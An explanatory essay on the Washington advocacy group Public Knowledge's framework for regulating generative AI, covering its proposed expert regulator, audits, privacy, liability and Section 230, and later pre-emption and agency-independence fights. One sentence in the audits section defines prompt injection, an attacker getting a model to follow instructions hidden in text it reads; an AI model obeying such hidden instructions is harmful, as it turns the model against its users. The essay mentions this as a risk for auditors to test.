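# Public Knowledge's framework for regulating generative AI

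## Public Knowledge and the 2023 debate over regulating AI

Public Knowledge is a non-profit advocacy organisation in Washington, DC, that works on consumer protection, competition, communications and copyright. In 2023 and early 2024, while Congress and the White House weighed new rules for artificial intelligence, its staff proposed how the United States should regulate generative AI (systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produce text, images, sound or code). They wanted the agencies that already oversee housing, credit and employment to apply existing law to AI, and they wanted Congress to create a federal regulator with expertise in the technology. They also opposed rules that only the largest companies could afford to meet.

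The group had worked on internet and telecommunications policy for two decades before it turned to AI. Garcia, McPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, described that work as promoting free expression, an open internet, and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. Garcia (2025) also listed preventing monopolies in emerging digital markets among the group's aims.

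Companies that build AI help fund Public Knowledge. The group states on its funding page that charitable foundations supply most of its revenue and that it takes no more than 10 percent of its annual budget from any one corporation. According to its 2024 donor list, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each gave at least $100,000, TikTok at least $50,000 and Amazon at least $25,000. Because these figures are minimums and the cap applies to each company separately, they do not show what share of the budget the technology industry provides as a whole. The group's positions do not consistently match its donors' interests. In 2023 its staff criticised OpenAI's regulatory proposals and called for stronger antitrust protections, but they also judged that most training of AI on copyrighted work is probably lawful, which suits developers.

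### Terms

A foundation model is a large, general model that others build products on. The company that creates it is the developer, and a company that uses it in a product or service is the deployer. If a bank runs a customer-service assistant on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Garcia (2023), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, also counted end users and suppliers of training data as participants, because a harm may start with any of the four.

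A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy, says weights "govern how those models behave". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

A sector regulator is an agency responsible for one field, such as the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which covers credit. Public Knowledge proposes an expert AI regulator that would work across fields, with power to make and enforce rules. The group had earlier proposed a digital platform regulator to oversee services such as search and social media, and its staff did not always distinguish between the two.

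"Licensing" has two unrelated meanings in this debate. Developer licensing requires a company to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. Content licensing means paying copyright holders for permission to train on their works.

### The 2018 paper

Public Knowledge first proposed a federal AI body four years before ChatGPT's release. It published *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy*, by its general counsel Ryan Clough, on 31 October 2018. Branigan (2018) reported the release the same day in *Advocates Call For New US Federal Authority On Artificial Intelligence*. The Nielsen Foundation supported the work. Clough started from the premise that AI errors don't affect everyone equally. In Public Knowledge's announcement, he said that AI can misjudge anyone, but that this is "significantly more likely to happen to the less powerful", who also have fewer means of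 redress.

Clough gave the new authority five functions, which Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines* (2018) spelled out:

1. Support sector regulators on problems that recur across their fields, such as bias, privacy, transparency and accountability. Agencies that work alone may duplicate effort or see only their own corner of a problem.
2. Protect public values when the government itself buys and uses AI. The authority would set good practice for agencies and help them avoid dependence on a single vendor.
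3. Attract AI practitioners to the civil service, so that officials elsewhere in government have someone to consult.
4. Identify gaps in the law, for instance on liability and discrimination, and work on slower problems such as economic disruption.
5. Coordinate American strategy on the international governance of AI, including policy towards China.

All five are ways to help the rest of government. Clough did not ask for an overarching regulator or sweeping power to make rules, as Axios noted. Congress would have to pass a law to create the authority, although a president could achieve some of it by executive order. Opponents of a larger government would object, and politicians might skew the new body's agenda. Public Knowledge answered that the new body would save money by reducing duplicate work across agencies.

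By 2023 the group wanted a more powerful body. Garcia repeated Clough's five functions and then asked for a regulator with rulemaking and enforcement authority over private companies. This was a large step from a body that advises other agencies, and Garcia acknowledged that the 2018 paper had stopped short of it. He supported the change partly by writing that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would warmly welcome such a regulator. His evidence for this is uneven. Brad Smith of Microsoft had called for a new government agency, but in the passage Garcia quoted, Kent Walker of Google asks only for sound government policy and does not mention an agency.

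### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Harold Feld, who had written Public Knowledge's 2019 case for a digital platform regulator, described the political effect in a June 2023 post for Public Knowledge, *AI Policy and the Uncanny Valley Freakout*. The uncanny valley is the unease people feel at things that look almost but not quite human. Feld wrote that researchers and advocates had warned about unregulated AI for a decade, but most people were unconcerned until they encountered software that could write and draw at nearly human level.

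Feld welcomed the attention but worried that lawmakers alarmed by machines that imitate people would write rules for those machines that fit other AI badly. He gave three examples of what he called "insanely boring technical" AI: software that makes wireless networks more efficient, tools that analyse tumours, and models that predict the path of wildfires. None of these needs to imitate a person, and universities or small firms can build many such systems, but they still carry risks. A wireless network that learns from the movements of phones can expose where their owners go, and a medical model trained on hospital records will have less data on patients who could not afford treatment.

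Congress took up these concerns on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government license the most capable models. It was unusual for a company to ask for regulation of its own products. Feld reported rare bipartisan agreement that the country needed new laws.

Public Knowledge wrote to the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, on the same day. Charlotte Slaiman, its competition policy director, signed the letter, *Submission for the Hearing Record* (2023). The subject line refers to a different hearing, on AI and copyright, but Slaiman did not discuss copyright. She wrote that existing agencies should use their current powers against fraudulent or discriminatory AI products, and that Congress should also give government experts the authority to set and enforce rules. She quoted Clough's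 2018 paper at length, though her request already went beyond his. She took no position on licensing, which was Altman's subject.

### NTIA's request for comment

NTIA had opened its own inquiry a month before the hearing. In a Federal Register (2023) notice of 13 April, the agency invited comments by 12 June on AI "accountability", meaning measures that give outsiders reliable evidence that a system is legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy.

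NTIA asked what evaluations companies should carry out before and after they deploy a system, and what part the federal government should play. According to NTIA's later summary, it also asked about regulatory requirements such as audits or licensing. Other questions concerned responsibility at each stage of a system's life, and whether policy should differ by sector, apply to all sectors alike, or combine the two. The agency also recognized that supposed accountability measures might hide risks instead of reducing them. It received roughly 1,447 written comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023), and Public Knowledge's was one of them.

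Those answers were not binding. NTIA is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy, and it promised only to draw on the comments for a report. The report came out on 27 March 2024 and includes *Requisites for AI Accountability*, a survey of points on which many commenters agreed. Such a report can recommend audits or a new regulator, but requiring audits of private companies takes an act of Congress, or an agency to which Congress has already given that power.

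The same is largely true of the other offices Public Knowledge wrote to. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2023) wanted comments for a national AI strategy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical standards. Public Knowledge was asking for binding law, but it made most of its case to bodies that could only pass the request along.

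### The main documents, in order

Public Knowledge keeps a dated list of its AI material, which includes dozens of posts, filings and press appearances. Seven texts on the list contain most of the framework.

- 12 June 2023, filing to NTIA. Nicholas Garcia, then policy counsel, wrote this, the fullest single statement. He dealt with regulators, audits and liability, and also with public research computing, a publicly owned AI model and a federal privacy law.
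- 29 June 2023, blog post. Feld argued for an expert agency over detailed legislation, on the ground that no statute could anticipate every use of AI. He also warned that licensing regimes designed for general, human-mimicking AI would shut out all but the largest companies.
- 7 July 2023, filing to OSTP. Garcia wrote it with Lisa McPherson, Meredith Filak Rose and Slaiman. They reused much of the June text on regulators and added material on disinformation, creative work and organised labour. Garcia and colleagues also took up the risk of human extinction, which they thought government should address without letting it crowd out harms already under way.
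- 30 October 2023, reply to President Biden's executive order on AI. Chris Lewis, the group's president and chief executive, called the order "an important first step" in a statement from Public Knowledge. He thought its reach limited to what federal agencies could do by example, through procurement and research, and asked Congress for a privacy law, stronger antitrust protections and an expert agency.
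- 8 November 2023, statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on privacy and liability. Lewis put the privacy law first and credited four colleagues, among them Feld and John Bergmayer. He was frank that the group had no comprehensive proposal on liability, only suggestions.
- 2 February 2024, filing to NIST, with no named author. Public Knowledge (2024) supported voluntary standards as a stepping stone but held that they would eventually need enforceable law behind them. It also urged NIST not to let the largest companies dominate the writing of standards and so keep out competitors.
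- 27 March 2024, second filing to NTIA. The executive order had told the agency to study powerful foundation models with widely available weights, and Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, responded to its questions. They filed on the day NTIA published its accountability report.

### The framework that emerges

Public Knowledge never combined these positions into one code, so this framework is a reconstruction from the texts above. Sector regulators would enforce existing law in their own fields, and using AI would excuse no one from it. Congress would create an expert AI regulator to support them, cover the gaps between their fields and make rules as the technology changes. Developers and deployers would open their systems to scrutiny, the government would help write the criteria for audits, and the law would specify who is responsible for which harms.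 A federal privacy law would limit the personal data that companies may collect and use. To keep the market open, the government would avoid rules that only dominant companies can satisfy and leave room for open-weight models. It would also consider a public option for AI, a publicly funded and democratically governed model that competes with private ones.

The texts disagree on where the new regulator would sit. Slaiman's letter of May 2023 placed it inside the digital platform regulator. Four weeks later, Garcia called the two proposals distinct because AI reaches well beyond online platforms, though he allowed that a single agency might make sense. By November, Lewis was asking for a digital regulator with authority over AI systems. Public Knowledge's current issue page likewise calls for a "sector-specific digital regulator" to work alongside existing agencies, and does not mention the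 separate AI agency in Garcia's filing.

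## Which regulators should act, and against which harms

In the June 2023 filing to NTIA, Garcia proposed that existing agencies apply the laws they already enforce and that an expert AI regulator handle what those agencies don't cover.

Garcia started with existing agencies because most AI harms are familiar. A landlord who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a program picks them out. Three examples showed agencies acting on this principle without waiting for Congress:

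- Housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had issued guidance on how software that screens tenants may violate the Fair Housing Act.
- Credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must still explain to applicants why they turned them down.
- Employment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department had begun updating their guidance on discrimination to cover programs that sort job applicants.

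Garcia wanted these agencies to have more staff, especially technologists, and new legal powers where old statutes leave gaps. But protections that rest on agency guidance may not last, because new leaders can withdraw the guidance without a vote in Congress.

To establish the expert AI regulator, Congress could create a new agency or greatly expand an existing one. The regulator would take on the functions Clough had listed in 2018, such as guiding the government's own use of AI and coordinating policy with other countries. Garcia wanted it to have a broad mandate, to avoid the classification disputes that have hampered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC's power over broadband has depended on whether internet access is legally a "telecommunications service" or an "information service". Garcia thought a single regulator was the simplest way to set common rules where they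 made sense, but did not insist on the same rules for every sector.

### One agency or two

Garcia treated the digital platform regulator as a sector regulator, responsible for AI on platforms much as HUD is responsible for AI in housing. It would also help with AI oversight indirectly, because the largest platforms own the cloud computing and consumer data that make them powerful in AI. Because of that overlap, Garcia allowed that one agency might regulate both platforms and AI.

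That November, Lewis (2023) proposed to senators a single agency with authority over "algorithmic decision making, AI systems, and the digital platforms that incorporate them". The agency would also help other agencies understand AI, support researchers' access to data and keep guidance on best practice up to date.

The choice affects which systems the regulator could oversee. A program that screens tenants may not involve an online platform. Lewis's wording would still cover it, but the "sector-specific digital regulator" on the Public Knowledge issue page might not.

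### Judging risk use by use

NTIA also asked how requirements should vary with risk. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had suggested extra protection in "sensitive domains" such as health, employment and personal finance. Garcia thought such a general standard would cover both too much and too little. A hospital's program for ordering bed linen falls within health but poses no danger, while only a specialist agency might notice a harmful use outside the listed fields. In the July 2023 filing, Garcia and colleagues cited communications networks as one omission from the list, although people depend on them for news, private conversation and free expression.

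Public Knowledge proposes a risk-based approach in which sector regulators would judge the danger of each use in its setting and match oversight to that danger. A disadvantage for developers is that they might have to wait for guidance from several agencies. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lists high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, so a company can look up its duties before it builds anything. The White House list was also less rigid than the criticism implies, since its drafters presented the domains as examples and left room for others.

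In his June 2023 post for Public Knowledge, Feld similarly used examples of systems from wireless networks, medicine and earth science to argue that how human a system seems is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

In wireless networks, AI can learn how temperature, humidity and sunlight slightly change the paths of bouncing signals. Adjusting for those changes across millions of phones frees a lot of capacity. Feld saw no copyright, discrimination or employment problem here, so a rule that made developers pay for all training data would hold the technology back for no benefit. But the same system could expose phone users' movements and show an attacker how to disrupt traffic. It might also predict the use of classified government networks from activity on neighbouring frequencies. Feld wrote that engineers can often prevent such problems at the design stage but find them very hard to fix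 later.

Feld's clearest contrast was between two medical uses. A chatbot that checks in patients may be unsettling because it talks like a person, but with proper oversight it could be among the safest uses of generative AI. A model that helps choose treatments may discriminate without anyone noticing, though it does not imitate a person. Gaps in hospital records can cause it to miss ways in which treatment should differ by gender, ethnicity or life history, even though tailoring treatment to such differences is a large part of these models' appeal. Feld still thought some systems that imitate people would need rules on human oversight, such as software that replaces radiologists or diagnoses patients by chat.

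In earth science, government agencies and universities build models that forecast dangerous weather or the path of a wildfire. Feld worried mainly about accuracy and access to data in this field. A community may use a forecast to decide whether to evacuate, and someone with an ideological agenda might try to bias the results.

These differences are why Feld preferred an expert agency to detailed legislation. He argued that general laws work well when lawmakers can draw a clear line or when judges can develop the law over time. His cases are good evidence for judging each use separately, but weaker evidence for creating a new agency. The FCC already oversees the airwaves and the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, including software, so only the earth-science models lack an obvious regulator.

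### Privacy

Privacy is the area where Public Knowledge thought existing law was plainly insufficient. Developers train language models on text from the internet that includes personal information, and Garcia pointed out that they don't have to tell the people concerned. Those people cannot find out whether a model was trained on their data. If the information is wrong, they cannot have it corrected or removed unless the developer deletes the whole model. Other countries already had laws they could use. Italy's data protection authority, for example, had required OpenAI to let users exercise rights over their data, including over its continued use in the model.

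Lewis urged the Senate to start from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that had cleared a House committee in 2022 but never reached a floor vote. Its central rule, data minimisation, would let a company use only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose. Lewis argued that this would leave less data to steal and spare people from reading long privacy policies. Developers would also know which data they could lawfully train on. The bill also prohibited algorithmic bias and required companies to assess and audit their systems for it.

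Lewis also wanted people to have the right to see, correct and delete their data. He called deletion "an especially powerful tool" because it discourages companies from collecting too much. But as Garcia's point about trained models implies, deletion is less powerful once a model has been trained on the data. A company can erase a record from a database, but it may have to retrain a model to remove what the model learned from the record. Minimisation is therefore more effective, because it keeps the data out before training begins.

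Lewis thought a privacy law would also weaken dominant companies, because they gather vast amounts of data on services they own. But he noted that start-ups generally get their data from intermediaries. Garcia and colleagues wanted restrictions on data brokers, which could hurt start-ups while the largest companies kept collecting data from their own users. Lewis acknowledged that a privacy law would not solve everything and also asked for stronger competition rules.

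### Extreme risks

In the July 2023 filing, Garcia and colleagues wanted government to address the risk of human extinction and prepare for AI with human-like general abilities, "even if these problems are low-probability", without neglecting present harms. They added that work on present harms would also help government understand the technology as it developed. They did not estimate the probability or argue that it was low.

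Without such an argument, the filing's contrast between improbable catastrophes and present harms is hard to assess. The contrast also largely omits dangers between the two, such as a model that helps someone attack a hospital's network.

The advice to keep working on present harms holds whether or not extreme risks are likely. But those risks strengthen the case for a central regulator, since no housing or credit agency is equipped to test a model's hacking ability before its release.

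Federal politicians have begun to address such risks. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to ArcaMax.

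### Objections to a new agency

Opponents fear that an AI agency would slow the industry. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer argued that America would not have led the world in digital technology if state computer bureaus had licensed every aspect of interstate computing. That comparison assumes a regulator that licenses products, which Garcia's filing does not propose. In response to the broader worry, Garcia said that an expert agency could choose not to enforce a requirement that proved harmful, and that Congress could make innovation part of the agency's mandate.

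Feld argues for an agency because it would be more flexible than Congress. But agencies take a long time to act, partly because they must follow strict procedures to issue rules and companies regularly challenge those rules in court. John Bergmayer, Public Knowledge's legal director, cited both constraints in a 2025 defense of federal agencies as proof that they are accountable.

Another danger is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. An AI regulator would be vulnerable because many of the specialists it needs work for those companies. Garcia argued in the regulator's favour that he expected OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to welcome it, but a sceptic could take their support as a warning. Public Knowledge would guard against capture with an explicit public-interest mandate, expertise inside government, and official involvement in writing audit criteria. These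 protections would help, but they wouldn't stop companies from hiring the regulator's best staff.

Garcia argued that going without a central body would waste more effort through duplication than creating one, because every agency would try to build its own AI expertise. This addresses repeated work but not overlapping authority. If a hiring tool discriminates because of a fault in the foundation model it is built on, both the employment commission and the AI regulator could claim the case, and Garcia did not say which would lead.

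### Biden's order and its revocation

Lewis thought President Biden's executive order of October 2023 could only lead by example, and his statement for Public Knowledge asked for legislation. He understated the order somewhat, since Biden also used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. But his request looked well founded, because a president cannot create a regulator with new powers over private companies by executive order, and a successor can cancel the order, as Trump did on 20 January 2025.

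Public Knowledge's *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan* (Garcia, 2025) asked the new administration for voluntary transparency standards, coordinated by NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, but did not mention a new regulator. Garcia may have been adapting to his audience, as the group's issue page still calls for one.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

While Congress failed to act, states passed their own AI laws. California's SB 53, for instance, protects employees who report catastrophic risks even when their company has broken no law, according to Transparency International U.S. (2025). Developers and their allies then pressed for pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) presents their argument that AI services cross state lines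 and should not face different rules in each state. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws 99 to 1 in 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025).

Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. A draft leaked in November 2025. Responding for Public Knowledge, senior policy advocate Nat Purser agreed with the President's wish for "one Federal Standard" but wrote that "only Congress can actually enact one". Trump signed the order on 11 December. Its main tools, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, were a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and the withholding of federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Trump also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* objected that the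 FCC has authority only over certain communications providers.

Purser (2026) argued in *Preemption Isn’t Governance. We Need a Federal Framework for AI* that Congress should pre-empt state law only issue by issue, and only where it provides strong federal protection on the same issue. History offers some support for this position, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically override state law without a federal replacement.

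The Obernolte–Trahan draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Its duties on catastrophic risk would replace part of what states do. To meet Purser's condition, it would also need a federal protection for every other subject where it blocks state law. In its *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America dismissed the proposed federal system as "weak and convoluted". The dispute was still open in December 2026, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on a debate between a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate.

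This dispute has given states a role that the 2023 filings barely considered. Garcia wanted a federal regulator to set uniform rules. Purser still wants national consistency where it is necessary, but would let states fill the gaps until Congress passes a law to replace theirs.

### Agencies without independence

In February 2025 Trump signed an order claiming control over agencies that Congress had made partly independent, such as the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Responding for Public Knowledge, Bergmayer said expert agencies need to be "free from day-to-day political control" to investigate powerful companies. Bergmayer rejected the charge that such agencies answer to nobody, arguing that presidents nominate their commissioners, Congress controls their budgets and courts review their rules.

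The following month Trump removed two FTC commissioners. Elise Phillips, policy counsel at Public Knowledge, predicted that the courts would "undoubtedly" reverse this. Bergmayer and Phillips (2025), in *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondents*, then asked the Supreme Court to uphold the commissioners' protection from removal. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled six to three that Congress may not restrict the President's power to remove members of agencies like the FTC, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reported. The President may now dismiss the heads of many other agencies at will, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026).

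The ruling matters more for the FTC, and for any AI regulator that Congress might set up as an independent commission, than for housing, because presidents could always dismiss the HUD secretary. Congress can still decide a commission's duties, budget and procedures, but it can no longer count on protecting the commissioners from dismissal.

If a statute leaves most decisions to the regulator, a president who dislikes its policies can replace its leaders and have them start changing the rules. This weakens Feld's argument for giving an agency wide discretion in place of detailed legislation. Specific duties written into law would be harder to undo but slower to adapt to new technology, which was Feld's reason for wanting an agency.

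## Transparency, audits and liability

Whichever agency enforces the rules needs evidence of how an AI system behaves, and the law has to make someone answerable when the system causes harm. In the June 2023 filing to NTIA, Garcia called audits, certificates and similar checks crucial sources of evidence but argued that they cannot make AI accountable without enforceable law to support them.

### Why audits need law behind them

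Garcia did not want audits to become "trust seals" that merely help customers choose between products. A seal does little for people affected by a product they did not choose. Suppose a tenant-screening tool reports an eviction that never happened, and the landlord rejects the applicant. The landlord chose the tool, so a seal would not have helped the applicant avoid it. A failed audit would help her only if someone could then make the seller fix or withdraw the tool. Garcia wanted that power to come from an enforceable framework that draws on consumer, product and public safety regulation.

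Garcia also wanted government to help write the tests. If companies wrote their own, a tenant-screening company could design an audit that measures how fast its tool produces reports but never checks whether the evictions in them took place. Garcia thought government involvement would stop private companies from "hijacking" the process and give the public a say in it. His audits would cover human rights, privacy, security, diversity and accessibility. An auditor can count invented evictions, but deciding how much unequal treatment is acceptable is a political choice. This is a good reason to involve elected government, although a new administration could then rewrite the criteria.

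Garcia warned against locking in today's audit methods. His example was prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions hidden in text it reads. Auditors had little reason to test for this before companies widely deployed language models. He also expected generative systems to need quite different audits from systems that classify things. He therefore cared less about the best current test than about keeping experts in government who could update and enforce the tests.

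In April 2023, Sara Collins, one of the colleagues Lewis credited in his Senate statement, criticised private oversight in a post for Public Knowledge, *AI Doesn't Need to Move Fast and Break Things*. She objected to a paper by Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. They proposed that governments specify the outcomes they want and authorise "private regulators" to compete for AI companies' business. These regulators could demand risk assessments, install monitoring hardware and collect fines. Competition would favour the regulator that delivered the outcomes at the lowest cost.

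Collins called Clark and Hadfield's scheme a repackaged version of industry's old case for self-regulation, which would be insufficient "at best" and would more likely give companies cover for harmful practices. The label is a little unfair, since the scheme's regulators could fine companies and would answer to government. Clark and Hadfield conceded, as Collins reported, that the scheme works only if governments supervise the regulators and keep industry from capturing them. This is a large concession, because a strict regulator may lose customers if companies can choose their regulator, and a government would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary just to tell strict regulators from lax ones.

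Others think mandatory audits would waste money. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation said American businesses should hire more AI developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. Garcia also worried about adaptability, but a voluntary framework doesn't protect the rejected tenant if the screening company declines to follow it.

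Voluntary measures were still the main federal approach to the most capable models in autumn 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump on 29 September, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

### Transparency for whom

Garcia described three possible forms of transparency: explaining decisions to the people they affect, auditing systems independently before deployment, and letting regulators examine models. He pointed out that lawmakers would have to decide whom a transparency rule should benefit and who must ensure compliance, but he did not answer these questions for each form.

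Explanations mainly serve the people a system judges. If a landlord using such a system has to tell an applicant that an eviction counted against her, she can show that it never happened. An explanation is less useful against discrimination, because one applicant cannot see how the system treats everyone else.

An independent audit before deployment would help landlords decide whether to buy the tool, and it would protect applicants without requiring them to do anything. The auditor could run the tool on a thousand people whose rental histories are known, count the false evictions it reports, and check whether they are more common for one group. The result may no longer hold if the developer updates the underlying model.

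To help with enforcement, Garcia wanted regulators to be able to examine models thoroughly, even where trade secrets or intellectual property law protect them. An investigator could then find out whether the eviction came from the foundation model or from the way the screening company used it. Neither the applicant nor an auditor the company hired could demand that much access. An agency would need skilled technologists to use it, which is one reason Garcia asked for an expert AI regulator.

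### Publishing the training data

In its February 2024 filing to NIST, Public Knowledge supported several kinds of documentation, including model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs. These help developers who build on someone else's model, deployers who need to know whether it suits their purpose, and users who want to judge how reliable its output is.

Public Knowledge proposed that publishing the full training data should satisfy any disclosure requirement. It worried that a duty to publish reports, summaries and evaluations of datasets would be a "compliance pitfall" for open-source, non-commercial and smaller developers, who have few staff to write them. Publishing the data would also let outsiders evaluate it for themselves, which Public Knowledge considered better than a summary.

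This would work well for a small team that trains on public-domain books or government records, but it is much harder to apply to a model trained on text from across the web.

One difficulty with publishing training data is privacy. Garcia had complained that people can't find out whether a model was trained on their personal information, and publication would let them search for it. But it would also let everyone else search for it, and copies would remain after the developer removed the original. A disclosure rule that rewards developers for releasing personal data in bulk would also be hard to reconcile with the data minimisation that Lewis wanted.

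Publishing a training dataset could also infringe copyright, even if a court accepts the training itself. Public Knowledge's staff thought most training on copyrighted works was probably lawful, but a developer who posts the dataset would be distributing whole books and articles to anyone who wants them.

Large developers treat how they select and clean their data as a trade secret. Few would disclose it to avoid writing a report, so the proposal would do little to open up the most widely used models. A small developer that uses web data might also prefer the report, since writing a summary costs less than defending a copyright suit. Publishing a list of sources and giving researchers and regulators supervised access to the data would avoid many of these problems, though someone would have to prepare the list and manage the access.

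### Detecting synthetic content

Public Knowledge also doubted that technical tools would solve the problem of AI-generated disinformation, judging them imperfect so far and unlikely to stay ahead of people determined to deceive. Generative AI lets more people produce false stories and lowers the cost. It also removes clues that researchers used to rely on, such as the language mistakes and cultural blunders of foreign propagandists.

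Public Knowledge recommended strengthening fact-based journalism, education in how to judge information, content moderation standards, and oversight of platforms and AI companies. These measures are slow, and most would not help someone harmed by a convincing fake tomorrow. The group's doubts apply most strongly to people determined to deceive. A tool that labels images when they are created can still help if the maker is willing to use it, and the group included transparency tools for users among its remedies.

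### What NTIA recommended in 2024

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) agrees with Garcia's filing on the main point about audits. The agency described accountability as a chain in which companies supply information, independent evaluators use it to test systems, and those responsible face consequences. Its eight recommendations include federal guidelines for audits and auditors, money for independent testing, and AI safeguards as a condition of federal contracts.

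NTIA differed from Garcia in counting market pressure among the possible consequences, alongside regulation and liability. Garcia had specifically rejected audits that only inform the market. NTIA's executive summary proposed mandatory evaluation or certification of high-risk systems "in some circumstances", but in a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) recommended without qualification that agencies require independent audits of these systems.

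NTIA also wanted the government to have stronger central capacity, in a new or existing body, to set common baseline requirements and perhaps keep registries of risky systems, incidents and audits. Garcia had gone further and asked for a regulator that could make rules. For disclosure, NTIA preferred standard formats, such as "nutrition labels" for AI, to the release of whole datasets. It would give researchers and regulators access to systems, subject to protections for privacy, security and intellectual property, while Garcia wanted regulators to see models despite trade secrets.

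The similarities do not show that Public Knowledge influenced the report. NTIA's executive summary credits commenters as a group without naming any of them.

NTIA recommended only that agencies work with interested parties on how existing liability rules apply to AI and whether to supplement them. Public Knowledge had already taken two different positions that went further.

### Two ways to assign liability

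Garcia proposed in June 2023 that responsibility should generally follow whichever party caused the harm. For the rejected tenant, the answer would depend on what went wrong:

- If a data provider supplied inaccurate records that attached someone else's eviction to her name, the provider would be responsible.
- If the foundation model had a design flaw that led it to make up facts, its developer would be.
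- If the screening company used a general model for a task it was unfit for, or failed to check its reports, the company would be liable as deployer.
- If the landlord knew the report was false and used it as an excuse to reject her, the landlord would be liable as the end user.

An invented eviction could easily involve two of these failures, with the model making up the record and the screening company passing it on unchecked. Garcia acknowledged that it can be hard to tell who introduced a problem even when the harm is obvious. He favoured a "both, and" approach in which everyone along the chain bears some responsibility, but he did not say how to divide the damages or who would have to prove the cause. A rule that required the applicant to trace the error would probably defeat her claim, because she has a rejection letter but no access to the model.

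In his November 2023 statement to the Senate, Lewis started by asking whether existing law covers the harm. For inaccurate tenant reports it probably does, since the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile them to follow reasonable procedures to keep them accurate. Where a new rule is necessary, he would place liability mainly on developers and deployers. They are sometimes the only ones who can see the model, its training data and its test results, so they are in the best position to find and prevent harm. Users would be liable for malicious or negligent acts but not for faults built into the system.

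Under this scheme the applicant would at least know which two companies to pursue. Lewis expected the choice between developer and deployer to depend on the facts, and he asked Congress to give judges guidelines for making it. In this example the deployer looks more responsible because it could have checked the eviction against court records, while the developer may not have known that anyone was using its model to screen tenants. The developer would look more responsible if it had promoted the model as reliable for background checks. A landlord who trusted the report in good faith would probably not be liable, but one who ignored the applicant's proof that it was wrong might be. Lewis did not say what should happen to data providers, one of Garcia's four parties.

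Lewis offered suggestions rather than a complete proposal. One was that a digital regulator could create safe harbors, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions. If the condition were passing an official audit, the screening company would have a strong reason to undergo one. But its tool might pass and still report an eviction that never happened, and the applicant could then lose her claim against the company.

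### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

The applicant could also lose if Section 230 protected the companies. This 1996 law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a Facebook user defames a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. A service loses the protection for content it helped create or develop.

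John Bergmayer argued in Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney*, published in 2023, that generative AI falls outside Section 230 because a language model generates new text and does not simply republish its training data. The people who wrote that data, and perhaps the user, might be called co-creators of the output, but the AI company would still be one too. Bergmayer compared the company to someone who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then makes a video repeating their claims, and who can't escape blame by saying where the claims came from.

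He also argued that Congress should not extend Section 230's protection to generative AI. Without a fuller system of AI regulation, he said, lawsuits were one of the few checks on dangerous products, and a shield would leave society to bear the harm while companies took the profits. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, agreed that Section 230 does not cover language models but wanted Congress to amend it to cover them at least in part. He feared that only large companies could afford the litigation. Bergmayer replied that large restaurant chains can also better afford a food-poisoning suit, but nobody thinks this is a reason to hold small restaurants less responsible for poisoning people.

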